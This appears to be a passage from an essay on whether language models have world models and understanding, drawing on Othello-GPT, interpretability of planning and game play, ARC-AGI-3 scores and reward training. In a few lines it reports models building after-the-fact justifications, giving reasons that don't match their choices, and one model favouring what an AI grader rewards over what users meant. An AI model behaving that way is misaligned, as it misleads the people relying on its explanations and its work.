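A network can predict valid moves very well without any model of the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows and is played until the grid is full. A program that picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

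They therefore designed stricter tests. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, a system with a coherent model should allow the same continuations after both. If the positions differ, it should identify some continuation that is legal in only one of them.

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to networks trained on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Some networks were trained on only the shortest routes, some on routes that were shortest under simulated traffic, and some on random walks. The table gives the results in percentages. In the last column, a random but valid turn replaced the turn the network predicted 10% of the time.

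| Training routes | Valid next turns | Consistency after two routes to the same place | Valid trips without detours | Valid trips with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100 | 10 | 99 | 8 |
| Shortest in simulated traffic | nearly 100 | 5 | 96 | 3 |
| Random walks | nearly 100 | 50 | 99 | 100 |

A probe could identify the current intersection more than 90% of the time in all three networks, but a probe can succeed even when a network's map is very poor. The map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the routes of the network trained on random walks had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. The network's occasional mistakes don't explain these flaws, because Vafa and colleagues got a much better map from correct routes to which they had added errors at the same rate.

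They also tested two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games passed and handled unexpected moves almost perfectly. The version trained on tournament games usually failed to recognise that different openings had led to the same board, and it failed immediately after an unexpected move. It was trained on only about 110,000 games, all between people trying to win.

This limits what we can infer from Othello-GPT about ordinary language models. Text about games mostly records sensible play, as the tournament games do, and a network trained only on sensible play has less need to represent positions that such play never reaches. General-purpose models also did poorly on the stricter tests. GPT-4 solved every three-person seating puzzle whose clues fully determined the answer. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it usually gave different answers for each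 set about which further statements were possible, scoring 0.21 out of 1 for consistency.

### Planning ahead

A network that outputs one token at a time can still prepare for later ones. The numbers it computes at one point in a text are available when it predicts the words that follow, so training can favour computations that only improve its predictions several words later.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, writes rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports that the researchers found candidate rhymes, including "rabbit", already active at the break between the lines. When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line that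 ended in "habit". According to Anthropic, the researchers had originally guessed that Claude was composing word by word without much forethought.

This refutes the idea that a language model chooses each word without regard to where the sentence is going. But a rhyme is a small plan. It involves only one word a short distance ahead, and nobody might interfere with it, whereas a player in a game may have to consider what the opponent will do next.

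Networks of the same general type can look further ahead in chess. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the program Leela Chess Zero represents the best moves later in a line of play, and that its choice of move in some positions depends on these representations. Leela was not trained to predict text, though, so the finding doesn't establish whether a network would learn to look ahead from text.

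Planning can also produce misleading explanations. A reader commenting on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a forum post about Anthropic's research, notes that Claude handled one mathematics problem much as it handled the rhyme, by settling on the result first and then finding steps that led to it. A model could likewise decide to defect and then compose an argument for defection.

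### Opponents and cooperation inside language models

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for representations of opponents inside three open models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In one experiment, the models repeatedly played two-option games with random payoffs against an opponent who chose each option with a fixed probability. The other experiments used a simplified poker game and The Chameleon, in which one player doesn't know a secret word and tries to hide this from the rest.

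Sobotka and colleagues used linear probes to estimate the hidden facts of each game, such as the opponent's probabilities or cards, from the models' internal states at the moment of choice. They also asked the models directly for the same facts. The probes were more accurate in four of five comparisons, so a model may contain better information about its opponent than it reports.

A simple predictor that used only the facts in the prompt estimated the opponent's probabilities nearly as well as the probes did, since counting past moves is enough. But it was close to chance at finding the Nash equilibrium of a new zero-sum game, while the probes did much better than chance. The equilibrium depends on all the payoffs together, so the networks had done at least part of that calculation.

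The models made poor use of their internal estimates of an opponent's strategy. Sobotka and colleagues edited the estimate and checked whether the model's choices moved towards those it makes against an opponent who actually plays the new strategy. The choices did so in about 70% of trials, where chance would give 50%. In poker, one model's choices moved the right way only about half the time. In about 95% of the repeated games, a best response to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's actual play.

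GPT-4 had the same problem in the Battle of the Sexes, where it predicted its partner's moves but didn't act on those predictions. This failure may not explain the whole gap, though. If the payoffs are independent random numbers, then in about half of games one option is best whatever the opponent does. A model that plays badly in those games has failed to compare its own payoffs. The models also had to answer with a single letter, so written reasoning might have narrowed the gap.

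The internal estimates also became less accurate when the model had to combine several steps to identify the type of opponent, and its updates to them followed the laws of probability less closely as a match went on. The opponent's first and latest moves were much easier to recover than those in the middle.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos looked for cooperation in models' internal states, mainly those of Llama-3-8B, a small model that usually defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When they read each of its 32 layers as if it were the last, the model leaned towards "Defect" through about three quarters of the network. The probability of "Cooperate" then rose to 95% in the second-to-last layer, and the final layer reduced it to 39%.

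They also found a direction, a fixed pattern of changes to the network's internal numbers, that controlled the choice. By setting its strength at one point in one layer, they could move the probability of cooperation smoothly from 0% to 92.5% while the model's text stayed fluent. But when they repeated the search with new prompts, they got an almost unrelated direction that barely worked in the same test, so they did not establish what the first direction represents.

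The larger models' cooperation depended heavily on how the choices were labeled. Three of them cooperated in every round of the ordinary game when they answered immediately. Changing the scale of the payoffs made little difference, but replacing "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square" reduced cooperation to between 36% and 52%. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that the models are competent but that their response to these words suppresses equilibrium play. The evidence that the models respond to the words is good. But in 48 random games with neutral labels, the best model came close to an equilibrium in only 42% and Llama-3-70B in none, so the models seem to lack competence too.

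They also propose that the size of the final layer's correction matches how each model plays when it reasons step by step, but their own results contradict this. Llama-3-70B's last layer still favours cooperation, at 82%, yet the model defected in nearly every round when it reasoned step by step.

Editing a model's internal states can also change how generous it is. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), strengthening a direction associated with altruism made a model give more of $100 to another player. Pushing hard in the opposite direction also increased some offers, so the network may not represent selfishness as simply the reverse of altruism. Under the strongest edits, the model sometimes gave reasons that didn't match its choice.

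### What happens to the claims of 2021

Bender and her co-authors denied that any model of the world lies behind a language model's text. Salvaggio read this as a claim about what the text is based on, which editing experiments can test. Othello-GPT's output depended on the board it represented, so training on form alone can produce a world model that the system uses. That result doesn't settle whether a chatbot has one for a particular subject, and the Manhattan networks show that good answers and successful probes aren't enough to infer it.

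The claim that language models have no model of the reader's mind is harder to assess. Language models can contain estimates of an opponent's strategy and cards, and a study of false belief by Sahin and colleagues found mechanisms that detect when a representation is out of date. These findings weaken the claim, but editing the estimates about an opponent has only a small effect, so play may depend on them only weakly.

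The claim that language models join words "haphazardly" now looks wrong, because a network can follow precise rules about diagonals or prepare a rhyme a line in advance. Even the larger models' response to the word "Cooperate" is systematic, though it fits the parrot image better than anything else here.

Othello-GPT weakens the inference that a model trained only on form has no world model. It doesn't challenge the claim that training data contain only form, because its own data contained nothing else. The warning about readers who supply coherence also applies to researchers, who choose what a probe looks for. To check that they haven't created the pattern they find, they need to compare the network with untrained ones and edit its internal states.

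None of these experiments shows communicative intent in Bender and Koller's sense. Claude's choice of "rabbit" gives some support to Piantadosi and Hill's weaker notion, in which an internal representation of a sentence's meaning helps produce the sentence. But Claude could aim for a rhyme without intending to communicate anything.

A critic can therefore accept every result and still deny that the models grasp meaning. If meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, the board represented inside Othello-GPT may be only more structure extracted from form. The moves and the rules completely determine the board, and the researchers, not the network, connected the network's numbers to discs. Sobotka and colleagues also say that their models' internal "beliefs" need not be beliefs in the philosopher's sense.

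This position is consistent, but it is more persuasive for bears and coconuts than for Othello, where the positions and legal moves are nearly all there is to know. A critic who thinks a network with a perfect internal board would still lack meaning also can't use illegal moves or an incoherent map as evidence that meaning is absent.

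## Success on new problems and training beyond text prediction

Outside researchers cannot look for an internal representation of a game board in the strongest language models, because the developers keep the parameters private. They can instead give these models problems whose answers nobody has written down, which a model can't solve by recalling the answer. But the strongest models have also had a lot of training beyond text prediction, so their success can't automatically be credited to prediction.

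### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of machine reasoning, released a collection of computer games without stated rules. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and on each turn presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell. A language model learns from its prompt that it is playing a game and should win, but not what counts as winning. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and avoided anything close to an existing game. They also treated two of their own games as too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions.

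One of the games, code-named s5i5, contains coloured mechanisms that get longer or shorter, a hub that turns, and controls that operate them. A player has to click to find out what each control does, then work out which arrangement completes the level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026, kept notes on this game in its own shorthand. The entry "14+=(59,11)" meant that clicking at those coordinates lengthens the mechanism with colour 14. Another entry was a plan: extend colour 8 to length 3, retract colour 10 to 2, then shorten colour 8 to 1.

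These notes are better evidence than most written reasoning. In the test's standard setup, a model's private reasoning disappears after each action, and only the notes it chooses to keep carry over, so Astra's later moves had to depend on the notes and the current screen.

Humans can solve all the games, in the sense that somebody can solve each one. Ten members of the public tried every game, and the foundation kept only those that at least two of them finished. A model's score for a level is

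(actions a typical successful person needed ÷ actions the model needed)²

with a cap on the credit for beating people. A model that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25%. Testers stop a model at five times the human number, where it would get 4%. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% overall. Since every finished level earns at least 4%, it can have finished no more than about an eighth of them, counting later levels more heavily as the test does.

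Scores then rose quickly. The adapted setup in the table keeps a model's reasoning between moves and condenses it when it gets too long.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |

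GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported. The November figures for the standard setup come from two 2026 blog posts by Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Cheaper models are far behind, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists 35% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 2.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5, two of the models whose random play Foster tested. We may therefore learn little about the largest models from these two models' weaknesses in matching pennies.

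### Why the setup matters

GPT-6 Astra gained 37 percentage points just from keeping its own earlier reasoning. People who took the test remembered their previous moves and conclusions, so the adapted setup is closer to the conditions they had. The standard setup has the advantage of being the same for every company. The two sides had already argued about this in the summer, when OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol with retained reasoning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI said that a benchmark always measures the surrounding technology along with the model. This also applies to human tests, since an exam taken without scratch paper measures something different from one taken with it.

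Other setups add more than memory. Researchers built one by hand while looking at a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one other game and left it at 0% on another. The researchers deserve some of the credit for the 97.1%.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. With this procedure, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13% to 95% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. Some of the gain came from using a higher reasoning setting to replay games with scores below 80 and keeping the better result. But the model's parameters stayed the same, so the 13% had badly understated what it could do. Millière and Rathkopf warned about this kind of failure.

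A new game can still be of a familiar kind. The foundation thinks that developers had trained models on huge numbers of puzzles resembling its two earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Those puzzles show a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other. When Google's Gemini 3 was given such a puzzle as bare numbers, it wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. The prompt hadn't mentioned these colours, but they match the numbers in the public version of the test.

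Developers may have prepared for the interactive games in the same way. Preparation certainly helps. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winner of a contest for systems that can run offline scored 72.56%. The foundation made the private games unlike the public ones to limit this advantage. Practice at working out unknown rules is also different from knowing the rules, because a system that has practised must still work out the rules of each new game.

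ARC Prize had predicted that even a model that finished the games would need many more actions than people. In the adapted setup, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, which it could not have done by trial and error.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, accepts in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that Astra builds symbolic world models, which he has argued for years that AI needs. He thinks the key question is how robust this ability is. Success in the games doesn't settle this, because their rules are fixed and each has a definite goal. One game, tu93, contains guards and moving patrols. When Astra could run code, it wrote a program to predict the patrols and another to check its predictions against the screen. But a patrol follows its route whatever the player expects, so predicting it differs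 from predicting a poker opponent, who can act on what they think the player expects.

### A proof nobody had written

Mathematics provides an even clearer case of an answer that was in no training text. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the non-trivial zeros of a function closely connected to the prime numbers lie on a single line. Mathematicians failed to prove it for more than 160 years. In November 2026 AI helped to prove it. That month, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentioned a claimed proof in Lean, obtained via Anthropic's Claude. Lean is a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

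A model could have learned from text that the hypothesis was probably true, because most experts said so, but it could not have learned the proof that way. The training data must have included many of the definitions and techniques, as any mathematician's education does, but someone or something had to combine them in a new way.

Proofs are good evidence of inferential understanding, which is largely the ability to work out what follows from what, but they are not evidence of understanding in the other senses. Lean checks a proof purely by its form, comparing each line with the rules of logic, and nobody thinks Lean understands prime numbers. Searle could say that Claude does the same thing on a larger scale. He would have to admit that manipulating symbols can lead to important mathematical discoveries, but that is consistent with his argument.

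The games and the proof together refute the claim that a language model's output only repeats its training data. They don't refute the claim that it recombines that data, but nearly every human proof also recombines earlier work. Whether the recombination counts as parroting depends on how well it fits the new problem, and here it fit exactly. Neither case shows that the model intended to communicate anything or felt satisfaction when it finished.

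### Correct by chance

Bender told her audience at Harvey Mudd that a language model's correct answers are correct "just by chance". If she meant chance in the ordinary sense, the games test her claim directly. Apart from some easy opening levels, the foundation accepted a level only if random play would finish it at most once in 10,000 tries. Random play would therefore finish five such levels in a row at most once in 10²⁰ tries. GPT-6.2 Astra finished every level of every game in its test.

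The proof needs a slightly different argument, because a system with a checker can make many guesses and keep the one that works. If a proof takes 1,000 steps with only two options at each, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10³⁰¹. Random guessing would never find the right one, however fast the checker was, so whatever generates the steps has to strongly favour good ones.

Bender may have been making the subtler point that the process isn't aimed at truth, so when the output is true, its truth played no part in producing it. A stopped clock is right twice a day in this sense, because it would show the same time whatever the actual time was.

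This version can also be tested by asking whether the output would have changed if the facts had been different. In s5i5, Astra found out what the controls did by using them. If the control at (59, 11) had shortened the mechanism, a player who wrote down "14+" would have lost track of the game within a few moves. Since Astra succeeded in dozens of games with different hidden rules, its notes must have varied with the rules, and its answers were right because of how the games worked.

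Her remark is more persuasive about questions where the model has nothing to check its answer against. If a model without a search tool is asked for the birthplace of a minor poet, it may name a likely town whether or not the poet was born there. In the same lecture, reported by The Student Life, Bender complained that a reader can't tell where a model's words came from, whereas a search engine leads to a source the reader can judge. This is a serious problem for the poet's birthplace, but much less so for a proof in Lean, which anyone can check without trusting whoever wrote it.

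### What reward adds to prediction

The 2021 paper described systems that learned by predicting text. Today's models also learn from rewards for successful outcomes, and they often write out long reasoning and use tools before they answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the company's work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together, without saying how much each contributed.

Reward training on checkable problems usually works with groups of attempts. The model writes, say, eight solutions to one problem, and a program marks each answer 1 or 0. Each attempt then gets an adjusted score:

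adjusted score = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If two of the eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right attempts score +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable.

Training with reward changes what the model can learn from a game. A model that predicts recorded games gets the lowest loss by expecting the player's moves, even the blunders, but a model that plays for reward loses points when it blunders. Its moves also affect what happens next, whereas a prediction doesn't change the recorded game. The model can therefore test what its moves cause, which the octopus could not do by listening in.

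Reward also gives a model something like an aim. This resembles wanting only to a limited extent, because the network never receives the reward. A training program uses the reward to adjust the network's parameters and then discards it.

How much grounding this provides depends on what produces the reward. In a mathematics problem, the checker compares one string of symbols with another, so Bender and Koller could fairly say that the model has still encountered only form. When the model is rewarded for code that runs correctly, it has had contact with what code does, which they said could not be learned from source code alone. In a game, the model deals directly with the moves and scores that words such as "defect" and "payoff" refer to. Even without further training, Astra's label "14+" was connected to a real control in s5i5 in much the same way as a human player's would be, because Astra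 could click on the control and see what happened.

None of this gives a model contact with actual bears and coconuts, which don't appear in either kind of training. It also does little to establish communicative intent, since passing a test doesn't require a listener. Mowshowitz finds GPT-6.2 Astra extremely good at hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted. He also thinks it is good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user meant that. This is one blogger's impression, but it is what one would expect from training that rewards results more reliably than understanding people.

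### New abilities or old ones

If reward only brings out abilities that pretraining had already created, a model's success is mostly due to text prediction. But if reward creates the abilities, that success isn't evidence that text prediction yields understanding. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 support both views.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a small model, Qwen3-4B, before and after reward training. They used 120 problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition. The original model got 10.0% of its answers right and the trained one 19.3%. They then had the original model write the solutions, but replaced its next token with the trained model's wherever the two models' top choices differed. This happened at only about 4% of positions, yet it raised accuracy to 18.4%, which accounts for 90.5% of the gain from reward training.

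A surprising amount of the gain came from the word "Alright", which the trained model habitually used to open its solutions. Forcing the original model to begin the same way raised its accuracy to 13.2%. Inserting words such as "Wait" at fixed points, to imitate the trained model's self-checking, did not reproduce the benefit of that model's later choices.

These results suggest that the original model could already produce most of a solution. It wrote 96% of the tokens, including most of the algebra. But the other 4% of a solution of about 6,200 tokens is roughly 250 tokens, and each one affects everything after it. A tutor who interrupted a student 250 times could give away much of the solution. The original model lacked the ability to recognize where to change direction, which may be a large part of solving a hard problem.

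The other main evidence that reward brings out existing abilities comes from giving models many attempts at each problem. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues in which original models caught up with their reward-trained versions when both had enough attempts. The original models could apparently already produce the solutions, but only rarely.

But requiring only one success in many attempts is a generous standard. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. The measure is useless for the Prisoner's Dilemma, because playing well means choosing the best move reliably, and a player who tosses a coin will almost certainly choose it at least once in ten tries.

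*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends the view that reward creates abilities. It argues that reward training improves small steps the model can already do, and that these combine into chains of reasoning the original model never produced. It cites experiments with artificial tasks in which reward-trained models solved problems that the original models missed even with many attempts. One task was Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target.

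Suppose a solution needs 30 steps and the original model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the solution about once in a billion attempts. If training raises the success rate to 90% per step, the model will complete it about 4% of the time. The original model could sometimes do each step, but in practice it could not solve the whole problem. The two sides may therefore be describing the same change, one by looking at the steps and the other at the whole solution.

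The evidence from games is weaker. Nie and colleagues' model solved games larger than any used in its reward training, but that training may have made it more reliable at a method it already used.

Pretraining still deserves much of the credit, because reward helps only when some of the model's attempts are better than others. If all eight attempts at a problem are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. A network that had never been trained on text would choose tokens at random and almost never produce a right answer. Leela Chess Zero could learn without human games because most positions have only a few dozen legal moves and even random play sometimes wins.

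Pretraining alone doesn't seem to be enough either. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the latest models without reasoning training still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, although a person solves one of that test's puzzles in about 30 seconds. GPT-6 Astra later scored 96.7% in the adapted setup with its reasoning effort set to "none", so reasoning at length before each move doesn't fully explain the later success. By then, whatever training had added was mostly in the network's parameters, mixed with what it had learned from text.
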